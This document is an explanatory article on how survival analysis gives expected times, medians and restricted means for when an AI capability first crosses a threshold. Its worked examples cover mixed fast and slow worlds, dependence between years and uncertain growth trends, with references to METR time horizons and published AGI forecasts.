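# Expected time until a capability threshold is crossed when the trend is uncertain

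## Crossing dates, yearly chances and expected times

The expected time to a capability threshold is the average wait, weighted by probability, until some ability first reaches a stated level. At present, AI forecasters ask for it most often. They want to know when an AI system will finish a month-long programming project unaided, or match human experts across most intellectual work. The estimate is hard because the chance of success changes from year to year and nobody knows exactly how fast the underlying ability is growing. The mathematics is much older than the AI forecasts and comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure.

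The *threshold* is the level of capability the forecaster is interested in. The *crossing time*, T, is the time from now until the capability first reaches that level. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, give the general form, in which the "first hitting time" is the earliest moment at which a changing quantity reaches the boundary of the states of interest. In one of their examples, an industrial strike ends when the distance between the positions of management and labour first reaches zero. They add that in most applications nobody can observe the changing quantity itself. This is also true of AI capability, which researchers have to infer from test scores.

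The *survival probability*, S(t), is the probability that the threshold is still uncrossed after t years. S(0) is 1, and S(t) never increases. The *median time* is when S(t) falls to one half, so crossing by then is as likely as not. The *expected time* is the probability-weighted average of the crossing time T. All three depend on the starting date, so the forecast has to state it. "Within five years" means by April 2030 if the count starts in April 2025, but by December 2031 if it starts in December 2026.

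### Yearly figures that people confuse

A sentence such as "there is a 40% chance in year 4" has at least three readings, and they lead to very different dates.

A stated chance for year t may be the *conditional yearly chance*, h(t), which is the probability of crossing in year t if no crossing has happened before. Statisticians call this the hazard. It may instead be the unconditional chance, as seen from today, that the first crossing falls in year t. This equals h(t) multiplied by S(t − 1), the probability that the threshold is still uncrossed at the start of year t. Or it may be the chance that the capability is above the threshold in year t, regardless of when it crossed.

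In the table's example, the chance of gaining a capability in a given year, if it has not been gained already, is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% in the first five years, and 50% in every year after that. Once gained, the capability is never lost.

| Year | Conditional chance of crossing | Chance that the first crossing falls in this year | Chance of being above the threshold at year's end | Survival probability |
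|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.900 |
| 2 | 20% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 0.720 |
| 3 | 30% | 21.6% | 49.6% | 0.504 |
| 4 | 40% | 20.2% | 69.8% | 0.302 |
| 5 | 50% | 15.1% | 84.9% | 0.151 |
| 6 | 50% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.076 |

Between year 3 and year 5, the columns move in opposite directions. The conditional chance rises from 30% to 50%, while the chance that the first crossing falls in that particular year drops from about 22% to 15%. The second figure drops because the crossing has probably already happened by year 5.

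The chance of being above the threshold at time t equals 1 − S(t), the chance of having crossed it by then, only if the capability cannot fall back. If it can, because a company withdraws a system or a score fluctuates around the threshold, the chance of being above the threshold in a given year may be well below the chance of having crossed it by then. Suppose the chance of being above the threshold is 30% in each of three years. If the capability is permanent once reached, a first crossing in year 2 or 3 would push that year's chance above 30%, so any crossing must come in year 1 and the chance of a crossing within three years is 30%. If the years are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

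### From yearly chances to an expected time

Getting past year t without a crossing means getting past year t − 1 without one and then not crossing in year t. In symbols, S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − h(t)). Starting from S(0) = 1 and applying the rule year by year gives

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

In the example, this is 0.9, then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, then 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.504, and so on down the last column of the table. Chen (2024) derives the formula by the same steps in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*.

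The product has the same form as the rule for independent events, but it is exact for any kind of dependence between years. Each factor is the probability of getting through year t without a crossing, *given* that there was none in any earlier year, so h(t) already accounts for what those years imply about year t.

A forecaster who puts the table's third column into the product, instead of the second, gets a survival probability of 39% after five years instead of the correct 15%. A subtler mistake is to estimate each year's chance from today's perspective without revising it for the case in which the threshold wasn't crossed in earlier years. This matters a good deal when an unknown common factor, such as the true growth rate, affects the chances in every year. One safeguard is to phrase the forecast as a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which applies only if every earlier answer was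 no. *Reduction Techniques for Survival Analysis* (2025) describes the statistical version, in which a model estimates the conditional chance for each interval as an ordinary yes-or-no classification, and the survival probabilities and unconditional chances are then calculated from those estimates.

The expected time comes from the same column. Every year that begins with the threshold uncrossed adds one year to the wait, and year t + 1 begins that way with probability S(t). So

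expected time = S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + S(3) + …

In the example, the first five terms are 1, 0.9, 0.72, 0.504 and 0.302, which sum to 3.43. From S(5) onward, each term is half the one before, and the remaining terms add 0.30. The expected time is therefore about 3.7 years. This counts a crossing at any point in year 4 as four years. If crossings fall evenly within each year, the average wait is half a year shorter, about 3.2 years. In continuous time, the sum becomes the area under the survival curve, and the hazard becomes a rate. Chen points out that this rate can exceed 1, unlike a yearly chance.

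The median only just falls in year 4, because S(3) is 0.504. Raising the first year's chance from 10% to 11% lowers S(3) to 0.498, which moves the median to year 3, but the expected time only falls from 3.73 to 3.70 years. A headline saying the median had "moved by a year" would be correct in whole years, even though the forecast had barely changed.

Adding the yearly chances overstates the probability of crossing. Here they add up to 10% + 20% + 30% + 40% = 100%, but the probability of crossing by the end of year 4 is 70%. The 40% chance in year 4 applies only if the threshold has not been crossed before then, which has a probability of about 50%, but the sum counts it in full. The error is small when the yearly chances are small. Four years at 1% each add up to 4%, and the correct figure is 3.94%, which is probably why people still add them. The unconditional chances in the third column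 can be added, because the first crossing can happen in only one year.

The other shortcut is to divide one by the average chance. When the conditional chance is the same p every year, the expected time is exactly 1/p, and people carry the rule over to chances that change. The result then depends on how many years are averaged. In the example, the first five chances average 30%, which gives 3.3 years, but the first four average 25%, which gives 4 years, and the average over a very long period approaches 50%, which gives 2 years. The average also ignores the order of the chances, although early ones matter more because the threshold is more likely to be still uncrossed when they apply. Reversing the first five chances, so that they fall from 50% to 10%, and keeping 50% a year afterwards leaves the average unchanged but reduces the expected time from 3.7 to 2.5 years.

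### When the average is infinite

Many thresholds are not certain to be crossed, unlike those discussed so far. Lee and Whitmore treat this as a normal feature of such models, giving the examples of marriages that never end in divorce and stock prices that never reach $100. In one of their cases, a randomly moving quantity starts at a distance x from the boundary and drifts away from it at an average speed μ, with variance σ² per unit of time. Its probability of ever reaching the boundary is exp(−2xμ/σ²). If x = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, this probability is about 37%, and in the other 63% of cases the crossing time T is infinite.

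Even a small chance that the capability never reaches the threshold makes the expected time infinite. Suppose there is a 5% probability that it never does, because the approach has a ceiling or because people stop working on it, and a 95% probability that the chances in the table apply. Then S(t) never falls below 0.05. The expected time is a sum of infinitely many terms, each at least 0.05, so it has no finite value. The same is true for any probability above zero, even 0.1%. Forecasters can seldom justify putting the chance of "never" at exactly zero, so a finite expected time in a published forecast usually depends on a cut-off or an assumption that the crossing will come, and the forecast ought to state it.

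Adding a 5% chance of "never" affects the median far less than the expected time. S(3) becomes 0.529 and S(4) becomes 0.337, so the median stays in year 4. The probability of crossing by the end of year 5 falls from 85% to 81%. Forecasters mostly report quantiles (the dates by which the probability reaches 10, 50 or 90%) or the probability of crossing by a named date, because neither depends on what happens in the remote future.

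The *restricted mean* is an average that stays finite because it counts every crossing after a stated cut-off year as if it fell at the cut-off. Royston and Parmar (2013) recommend it for clinical trials in *Restricted mean survival time*. They define it as the mean of the smaller of T and the cut-off, which equals the area under the survival curve up to the cut-off. When T is the time to death and the cut-off is ten years, it is a ten-year life expectancy. In yearly steps, it is the sum S(0) + S(1) + …, ending one year before the cut-off. For the example with a 5% chance of "never", the restricted mean is 4.5 years with a cut-off of 20 years, 6.0 with 50 and 8.5 with 100. Past the first couple of decades, each extra year of cut-off adds 0.05 years. A restricted mean is therefore close to meaningless without its cut-off, and Royston and Parmar insist that the analyst make the choice explicit.

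A milder version of the trouble arises even when the crossing is certain. The expected time depends on the chances in every future year, and nobody has much idea what they will be in twenty years. If the yearly chance in the example is 5% after the first five years instead of 50%, the median stays the same, but the expected time rises from 3.7 to 6.5 years. Medical statisticians face the same limit with patients who are still alive when a study ends. *An application of restricted mean survival time in a competing risks setting* points out that data alone give the full mean only if the survival curve reaches zero during the observation period. Otherwise, estimating the mean requires extrapolation.

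Readers need to check which summary a forecast uses, because several are in use. In the example, one set of chances gives a most likely year of 3, a median in year 4 and an expected time of 3.7 years. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, complained that several newspapers had confused different summaries of its forecasts. They compared the group's old most likely year with a newer date, which its model produced when every input was set to its median value. That newer date is neither a most likely year nor, in general, a median, so the comparison misrepresented how the group's view had changed.

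### What counts as crossing

All of this assumes a threshold that an outsider could check. How the threshold is worded can shift the crossing date by years, even before any statistical analysis.

Two forecasters can agree on every fact about AI progress and still give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) a decade apart, because they define it differently. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, notes that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential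 faculties.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the test conditions as well as the choice of test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The same model would therefore fall well short of a 90% threshold with the standard software but cross it comfortably with the other.

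The crossing date also depends on how reliably the model must succeed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the evaluators fit a curve of success probability against task length and find the length at which it crosses 50% or 80%. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's report reproduced in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5 had therefore passed a threshold of one-hour tasks at 50% reliability but not at 80%. The two horizons are about two and a half doublings apart, so if both doubled every six months, the 80% horizon would reach one hour about fifteen months after the 50%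 horizon did.

The choice of fitted curve also adds uncertainty. METR (2026) reported in March that its standard curve is very sensitive to how models perform on the easiest tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. At the same assumed pace, doubling the 80% horizon makes its crossing date six months earlier, even though the model has not changed. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the test cannot confirm that a model has crossed a threshold of a week or a month of work.

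The crossing date also depends on whose systems count. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's assessment of November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence about public models, but laboratories have stronger ones. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and attributed it to an internal model more capable than Astra. That September, AGI Society described the proof as still open to independent scrutiny. If the proof holds, the threshold "the first AI system to solve this problem" was crossed inside the company before outsiders could know of it, and "the first publicly available system to solve it" would be a separate threshold with its own date.

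## How dependence between years changes the expected time

In the product formula, each year's chance must assume that the threshold was not crossed in earlier years. Forecasters usually have a chance for each year as seen from today, say 20%, which averages over unknowns such as the capability's true growth rate or the difficulty of the remaining problems. When the same unknown affects every year, using these averages in the formula makes the expected time too short, sometimes several times too short.

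Suppose the chance of crossing the threshold, in every year that begins with it uncrossed, is 38% in a fast world and 2% in a slow world. The forecaster thinks the two worlds equally likely, so for any single year the chance seen from today is 20%.

The expected time until a crossing depends on whether the yearly chances are independent. Suppose a fair coin toss selects either a fast world, with a 38% chance of crossing each year, or a slow world, with a 2% chance, so the chance in the first year is 20%. If the coin is tossed again every January, the chance remains 20% each year until the crossing, and the expected time is 1/0.2, or 5 years. If a single toss settles the world for good, the expected time is 1/0.38, or about 2.6 years, in the fast world and 1/0.02, or 50 years, in the slow one, for an average of 26.3 years.

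Replacing a fresh toss every year with a single toss moves the median only from year 4 to year 5. After four years, the survival probability is 41% with yearly tosses and 54% with a single toss, and after five years it is 33% and just under 50%. After 20 years, it is about 1% with yearly tosses and 33% with a single toss. The slow world contributes 25 of the 26.3 years expected with a single toss, so the expected time depends mostly on how slow the slow world is. If the yearly chances were 39% and 1% instead of 38% and 2%, they would still average 20%, but the expected time would be 51 years. With 40% and 0%, it would be infinite.

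### Why a common factor lengthens the wait

Suppose the yearly chance p of crossing the threshold is the same in both years but unknown, and is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38. For a given p, the threshold is still uncrossed after two years with probability (1 − p)², so the overall probability is the average of 0.98² and 0.62², which is 0.6724. If the years were independent, each with the average chance of 0.2, the probability would be 0.8², or 0.64. The difference of 0.0324 is the variance of p, because the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance.

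For more years, let Z be the common factor and p₁(Z), p₂(Z) and so on the yearly chances once Z is known. Assume that the years are independent given Z, and that a higher Z never lowers the chance in any year. Then, with E for the average over Z,

E[(1 − p₁(Z)) × … × (1 − pₙ(Z))] ≥ E[1 − p₁(Z)] × … × E[1 − pₙ(Z)].

The left side is the true survival probability S(n), and the right side is what a forecaster gets by multiplying averaged chances. None of the factors ever rises with Z. For any two factors f and g and two independent draws Z and Z′, the differences f(Z) − f(Z′) and g(Z) − g(Z′) therefore never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. The average of that product is 2E[fg] − 2E[f]E[g], so E[fg] is at least E[f]E[g]. The product fg also never rises with Z, so the same argument extends to the remaining factors one at a time. Since the expected time is the sum of the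 survival probabilities, multiplying averages never overestimates it under these assumptions.

Real forecasts have more than one unknown, and the unknowns may change over time. Esary, Proschan and Walkup give a general condition in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966) and its companion paper, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). They call a set of random variables *associated* if any two functions of them that are nondecreasing in each variable have a covariance of zero or more. Let Xₜ be 1 if an attempt in year t would succeed and 0 if it would fail. If the X's are associated, the probability that attempts would fail in every year is at least the product of the separate probabilities of failure.

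Esary and colleagues prove rules that make it unnecessary to check every pair of functions. Independent variables are associated, and so are any non-decreasing functions of associated variables. A forecast that draws a growth rate, a research budget and each year's luck independently therefore meets the condition, as long as a higher value of any of them never lowers the chance of crossing the threshold in any year.

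Correlations between pairs of years are not enough to determine the chance that every year fails. Suppose each of three years has a 50% chance of success, and the four patterns in which exactly one year or all three succeed are equally likely. Any two of the years are independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Multiplying the three failure probabilities gives a 12.5% chance that all three years fail, but the true chance is zero because at least one year always succeeds.

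### How long a fast or slow period lasts

Between a fresh toss every year and a single toss lies the case in which the world sometimes changes. Let it switch from fast to slow, or from slow to fast, with probability s at the end of each year. Write F for the expected time starting from a fast year and L for the expected time starting from a slow one. Each wait consists of one year plus, if no crossing happens, the expected wait from whatever state comes next:

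F = 1 + 0.62 × [(1 − s)F + sL]

L = 1 + 0.98 × [(1 − s)L + sF]

With s = 10%, the solution is F = 3.9 years and L = 11.7 years, which average 7.8 years. For any s, the average is (0.2 + 1.6s) / (0.0076 + 0.3848s) years.

| Chance of a switch each year | Expected time | Median | Still uncrossed after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent years) | 5.0 years | year 4 | 1% |
| 20% | 6.1 years | year 4 | 4% |
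| 10% | 7.8 years | year 4 | 9% |
| 5% | 10.4 years | year 5 | 16% |
| 2% | 15.2 years | year 5 | 25% |
| 0% (fixed for good) | 26.3 years | year 5 | 33% |

At s = 10%, a slow period lasts ten years on average, but the expected time is less than three years longer than with independent years. Most of the increase comes at the bottom of the table, where going from a 2% chance of a switch to none adds 11 years. Those two cases are hard to tell apart from experience, because a 2% chance means one switch every fifty years on average.

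Economists have faced the same problem with long-term interest rates. The present value of a future payment depends on a product of yearly discount factors, just as the survival probability is a product of yearly chances, and the uncertain interest rate corresponds to the uncertain chance. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, consider $1,000 due in 200 years. At a certain rate of 4%, it is worth 34 cents today. If the rate is permanently either 1% or 7%, with equal probability, it is worth $68, because the low-rate case accounts for nearly all the value. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, had already concluded that the appropriate discount rate approaches the lowest possible rate as the payment moves further into the future.

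Newell and Pizer stress that uncertainty about the interest rate has little effect unless the rate is also persistent, so that low years tend to follow low years. They could not determine how persistent it is from two centuries of US data. Their estimate, 0.98 on a scale where 1 means that deviations never fade, was compatible with both a rate that wanders without limit and one that slowly returns to an average. Uncertainty raises the present value of a payment 400 years away more than 40,000-fold if the rate wanders and 130-fold if it returns to an average. Forecasters of a capability threshold generally have a much shorter record than two centuries, so they must choose s mostly by judgement.

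Hydrologists have a related problem with the "return period" of a flood. Over a long record, the average gap between flood years depends only on how frequent they are. If floods followed the switching example with s = 10% and came in one year out of five, the average gap would be five years. But the expected wait from a date picked without regard to past floods would be 7.8 years, because floods would come in clusters and most dates in a long dry spell would be far from the next one. *One hundred years of return period* (Volpi, Fiori and colleagues, 2015) shows that correlation over time changes the shape of the waiting-time distribution, and warns that the return period alone can mislead engineers about the probability of failure.

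### Why the chance falls after quiet years

If the world is fixed, each year without a crossing is evidence for the slow world. Such a year has probability 0.62 in the fast world and 0.98 in the slow one, so it multiplies the odds on the fast world by 0.62/0.98, or about 0.63. After one such year, the probability of the fast world drops from 50% to 39%. The chance of a crossing in year 2, given none in year 1, is then 0.39 × 38% + 0.61 × 2%, or 16%. After four years without a crossing, the probability of the fast world is 14%. The chance of a crossing, given none earlier, is 12% in year 3, 9% in year 4, 7% in year 5 and 2.6% in year 10.

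Multiplying the yearly survival probabilities of 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93 in the product formula gives the correct five-year survival probability of about 50%, whereas using 0.80 for every year gives 33%. If the world can switch, the conditional chance of crossing stops falling sooner, because a slow world may have turned fast in the meantime. It levels off at about 10% when s is 10%, and at about 4% when s is 2%.

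Statisticians found the same pattern in machines and people. In *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) credit Proschan with a well-known 1963 example in which items with constant failure rates, when mixed, have a falling failure rate overall. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) applied the idea to human death rates in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*. Their main formula, later restated in Vaupel and Yashin's *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, gives a population's death rate as the average of its surviving members' rates. Frail people tend to die first, so the average shifts towards the lower rates of the robust.

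Vaupel and Yashin (1983), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, use people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending falls with time, to show how a falling hazard can mislead. In their example, 60% of a group have a constant hazard of 0.06 and 40% have a constant hazard of 0.01. The group's hazard starts at 0.04 and falls towards 0.01, although no individual's hazard changes. A forecaster who sees the yearly chance of a crossing fall from 20% to 7% could likewise conclude, mistakenly, that the problem is getting harder.

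Crossing the threshold might actually be getting harder. If easy gains run out in a single world, so that the yearly chance of crossing falls from 20% to 16% to 12%, the survival curve and expected time are exactly the same as for the mixture. Vaupel and Yashin make the general point that a mixed population and a population of identical members can have the same curve. Some curves, however, cannot come from particular kinds of mixture. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) treats a mortality model in which each person carries a random number of "clocks", each with a constant rate, and finds that these clocks can produce a falling hazard only if that hazard is a mixture of exponentially declining curves.

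Which explanation is right affects how the forecast should respond to new evidence. Suppose that after four years without a crossing, a new measurement shows beyond doubt that the capability is growing at the fast world's rate. The chance of a crossing in year 5 then rises from 7% to 38% in the mixture, but stays at 7% if easy gains have run out.

For AI, a constant chance in each world is a poor assumption, since forecasters mostly expect the yearly chance to rise as systems improve. But even if the chance never falls in either world, uncertainty about which world we are in can make the combined chance fall. Suppose the fast world has the chances from the earlier table, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, then stays at 50% a year, while the slow world's chance is 1% in year 1, 2% in year 2, and so on. If the two worlds are equally likely at the start, the combined conditional chance is 5.5% in the first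 year, rises to about 17% in year 4, falls to 10% by year 8 and then starts to rise again. It falls because, if the threshold hasn't been crossed by year 8, the fast world is very improbable, and the slow world's chance is still low.

Gurland and Sethuraman give the exact condition for two components in continuous time. The combined hazard falls whenever, among the survivors, the average rate at which the separate hazards are rising is less than the variance of those hazards. If the hazards differ widely between worlds, the combined hazard can therefore fall even when the hazard within each world is rising quite steeply. In one of their examples, 95% of the items have an exponentially rising failure rate and 5% have a constant one, and the combined failure rate starts to fall almost immediately.

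A published AI forecast has this rising and falling shape. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has given a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) divides it by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. The chance of arrival in each term, if it hasn't happened before then, is 28%, then 35/72 = 49%, then 13/37 = 35%. About three years of the current term remained when Ord wrote, so these correspond to roughly 10, 15 and 10% a year. The chance could fall in the third term even if Kokotajlo doesn't expect progress to slow in the 2030s, because reaching 2033 without crossing the threshold would itself be a reason to believe that it is further away than it looked.

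### Dependence that shortens the wait

A failure can also make success in the following year more likely. Suppose a research group has five candidate methods, knows that exactly one of them works, and tries a different one each year. At the start, each of the five years has a 20% chance of being the year the group succeeds. But if all earlier attempts have failed, the chance of success rises each year, from 20% to 25, 33, 50 and finally 100%. The expected time is 3 years, whereas it would be 5 if the chance stayed at 20% after every failure.

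In *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, Joag-Dev and Proschan (1983) define the matching condition, under which non-decreasing functions of separate groups of variables never have a positive covariance. The product inequality then reverses, so multiplying the averaged chances overstates survival. One of their cases is sampling without replacement, as in the example of the five methods.

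This can also happen in the two-world example. If the world is certain to switch every year, a slow year always follows a fast one, and the expected time is 4.6 years. Association fails here because, for a process that moves between two states in yearly steps, Esary and colleagues require the chances of staying in each state to add up to at least 1. In this example, that means s must be 50% or less. The same reversal can happen with a common factor that helps in some years and hurts in others. For example, a burst of investment might bring forward next year's experiments and leave less money for the year after.

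Both kinds of dependence often operate at once. If the five methods have only a 50% chance of including one that works, the conditional chance of success rises from 10% in year 1 to 17% in year 5 as the group eliminates candidates, while the probability that the list contains a working method falls from 50% to 17%. After a fifth failure the list is empty, and the chance depends on what the group thinks of next. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the group is more uncertain about which method works or about whether any of them does. For broad AI thresholds, I expect the second kind of uncertainty to matter more, since growth rates and the difficulty of the target affect all years alike.

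### Being above the threshold in a given year

Suppose a forecast gives a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of being above the threshold in years 1, 2 and 3. Treating the years as independent gives a 75% chance of a crossing by the end of year 3 (1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4). If the capability never falls back below the threshold, the chance is the year 3 figure, 60%.

A permanent capability is an extreme case of association. Esary and colleagues use the opposite case, a device that stays failed once it has failed. Over three years, a permanent capability has only four possible histories: "never above", "above from year 3", "above from year 2" and "above from year 1". Each is at least as high in every year as the one listed before it.

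Without assumptions about dependence, the chance of a crossing is at least the largest yearly probability and at most the sum of the yearly probabilities, capped at 100%. In this example, the range is 60% to 100%. The upper end requires the capability to be above the threshold in exactly one of the three years, which is hard to imagine for most technologies. Assuming positive association narrows the range to 60% to 75%. The range is narrow even without that assumption when the yearly probabilities are small. With 5%, 10% and 20%, it runs from 20% to 35%, and independence gives 32%.

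A forecaster can check the assumption of permanence by seeing whether the yearly probabilities ever fall. If they drop from 60% one year to 50% the next, for example, the forecast implies that the capability can be lost. The largest yearly probability is then only a lower limit on the probability that the threshold has been crossed at some point.

### Building dependence into a forecast

The methods below are for yearly probabilities as estimated today. Conditional probabilities already include the effect of dependence, so adjusting them for it would count it twice.

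A common-factor mixture is the simplest way to model dependence between years. The forecaster lists possible values of the unknown factor, gives each a probability, works out the survival curve for each value and averages the curves. Averaging the yearly chances first would wrongly treat the years as independent. Combining the distributions of forecasters who disagree has the same structure, and so does Laplace's rule, which spreads belief evenly over every possible constant yearly chance.

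The method's expected time is misleading when the slow worlds in the list are chosen carelessly. Suppose the yearly chance is 56% with probability 20% and 11% with probability 80%. The average chance is again 20%, and the variance, the correlation between any two years and the median of year 5 are also the same as in the original example. But the expected time is 7.6 years instead of 26.3, because the slow world is less slow. A smooth distribution has the same problem. Vaupel and Yashin favour the gamma distribution for its convenient formulas. In continuous time, if the hazard has a gamma distribution with mean m and standard deviation km, the expected time is 1/(m(1 − k²)). This becomes infinite once k reaches 1, even though the hazard is above zero in every possible world.

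A model with **switching states** suits factors that can change, such as funding or the pace of hardware improvement. The forecaster needs the chance of crossing in each state and the chances of moving between states. With more than two states, the expected times come from solving one linear equation per state. The usual version assumes that a slow period is equally likely to end in any year, however long it has already lasted. A permanent obstacle needs a state with no exit instead, and the expected time depends heavily on which assumption is used.

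**A copula** is a function that joins separate probabilities into a joint distribution with a chosen form of dependence. In the common normal version, each year gets a hidden score from a bell curve and is a success if that score falls in the lowest 20%. The forecaster sets the correlation between the scores. This keeps each year's chance at exactly 20%, which is useful when the yearly chances come from another source. But the choice of copula also determines how likely long runs of failure are, which is hard to estimate from a few years of data. If every pair of years has the same correlation between its scores, the expected time is finite only when that correlation is below 0.5. A forecaster who raises it from 0.4 to 0.5 to be cautious therefore makes the expected time infinite, perhaps without noticing.

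**Simulating whole paths** works under almost any assumptions. Each run draws the lasting unknowns once, adds new random variation each year, and records the first year in which the capability reaches the threshold. It is an easy programming error to redraw the growth rate every year, which would reduce the expected time in the two-world example from 26.3 years to 5. Leaving out runs that end without a crossing also makes the estimate too low. If the simulation stops after 20 years, averaging only the runs that crossed gives 4.4 years in the two-world example with a fixed growth rate. Counting the unfinished runs as 20 years gives the restricted mean, 9.6 years.

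**Bounds without a model** can be calculated from the yearly probabilities alone. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews methods of this kind for risk analysts who have little or no information about dependence. The bounds are correct if the yearly probabilities are, but they may be too wide to be useful. If a forecaster knows only that an attempt in any given year would succeed with probability 20%, the expected time could be as short as 3 years, as in the example of the five methods. It could also be infinite, if there is a 20% probability that every attempt would succeed and an 80% probability that none ever would. Assuming positive association raises the lower bound to 5 years but leaves the upper bound infinite.

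## When an uncertain trend reaches a fixed level

The earlier examples took the yearly chances as given. Forecasters who can measure how a capability grows can derive those chances, and the expected time, from its trend. Let the *gap*, a, be the number of doublings between today's level and the threshold, and let g be the number of doublings a year. If growth is steady, the crossing time is

T = a / g.

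Counting in doublings turns exponential growth into a straight line. The crossing time stays the same, because a quantity reaches a level at the same moment its logarithm reaches the logarithm of that level. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, use the same equivalence to apply results for straight-line trends to exponential growth.

### Growth rates and doubling times

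If a capability is 6 doublings below a threshold and is equally likely to grow by 1 or 3 doublings a year, the crossing takes either 6 years or 2 years, so the expected time is 4 years. Dividing the gap by the average growth rate of 2 doublings a year gives only 3 years. This underestimates the expected time because slowing from 2 doublings a year to 1 adds 3 years, while speeding up from 2 to 3 saves only 1.

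Any uncertainty about g has this effect, because the average of 1/g is always larger than 1 divided by the average of g. For two equally likely rates with mean m, the expected time is a/(m(1 − c²)), where c is the standard deviation of g divided by m. In the example, c is 0.5 and the expected time is a third longer than the shortcut's estimate. If c were 0.2, it would be 4% longer.

The problem disappears if the forecaster averages doubling times instead of rates. The two rates correspond to doubling times of 12 and 4 months, which average 8 months, and six doublings of 8 months take 4 years. But a forecaster who thinks in doubling times would probably describe the uncertainty differently, for example as "six months, give or take three". If the doubling time is either 3 or 9 months, the expected time for six doublings is 3 years, the same as if the doubling time were known to be six months.

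In each row of this table, the central estimate is 2 doublings a year, and the fast rate is three times the slow one.

| Uncertainty is symmetric in | Slow case | Fast case | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| the growth rate | 1 a year (12 months) | 3 a year (4 months) | 4.0 years |
| the logarithm of either | 1.15 a year (10.4 months) | 3.46 a year (3.5 months) | 3.5 years |
| the doubling time | 1.33 a year (9 months) | 4 a year (3 months) | 3.0 years |

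The rows differ because their ranges cover different growth rates. "One to three doublings a year" allows for a doubling time of a year, but "three to nine months" does not. Choosing a scale therefore involves an assumption about how slow growth might be. A forecaster can test this choice by converting the range to the other scale and checking whether both ends still look right.

### Shocks from year to year

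Growth is also uneven. Suppose each year's growth is μ doublings plus an independent random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The continuous version of this model is *Brownian motion with drift* μ, also known as a Wiener process. If μ is positive and known, the crossing time follows the *inverse Gaussian* distribution. *Capacity Scaling Laws for Boundary-Induced Drift-Diffusion Noise Channels* (2026) uses this distribution, with mean a/μ, for the time a drifting particle takes to reach a receiver. *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) gives the variance for σ = 1, which becomes aσ²/μ³ for general σ.

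With a = 6, μ = 2 and σ = 1, the expected time is 3 years, the same as with no shocks, and the standard deviation is about ten months. At the crossing time T, total progress is exactly a, and it also equals μT plus the sum of the shocks so far. That sum averages zero, even though T is random, because nothing in the past predicts the next shock. So a = μE[T]. The sum also equals a − μT, and its square averages σ²E[T], so μ²Var(T) = σ²E[T].

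Growth is therefore expected to return to μ after an unlucky year, whereas a slow trend reduces growth in every later year as well. This dependence through a common factor is what lengthened the wait in the two-world example.

Shocks do pull the median below the mean. In the example the median is 2.88 years, and if σ were 2 it would be about 2.6, with the mean still at 3. Aalen and Gjessing give the distribution function, which for a rising quantity is

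P(T ≤ t) = Φ((μt − a)/(σ√t)) + exp(2aμ/σ²) × Φ(−(a + μt)/(σ√t)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The first term is the chance of being above the threshold at time t. The second is the chance of having crossed it earlier and slipped back. At t = 3 the first term is exactly 50% and the second is 5.6%, so the probability of a crossing by then is already above one half. The mean stays at 3 because late crossings can be very late, whereas early ones cannot come before today.

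Some capability measures record the best result so far, so they can never fall. *On competing risk and degradation processes* models ageing equipment with a process of this kind, the "Wiener maximum process". The running maximum reaches a new level exactly when the underlying process first does, so the two have the same first crossing times.

Other shocks have only temporary effects. A test score may be a little high one month and a little low the next, while the true capability follows a fixed line. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) contrasts a random walk with drift, in which shocks accumulate, with noise around a fixed trend, which it calls "purely transitory".

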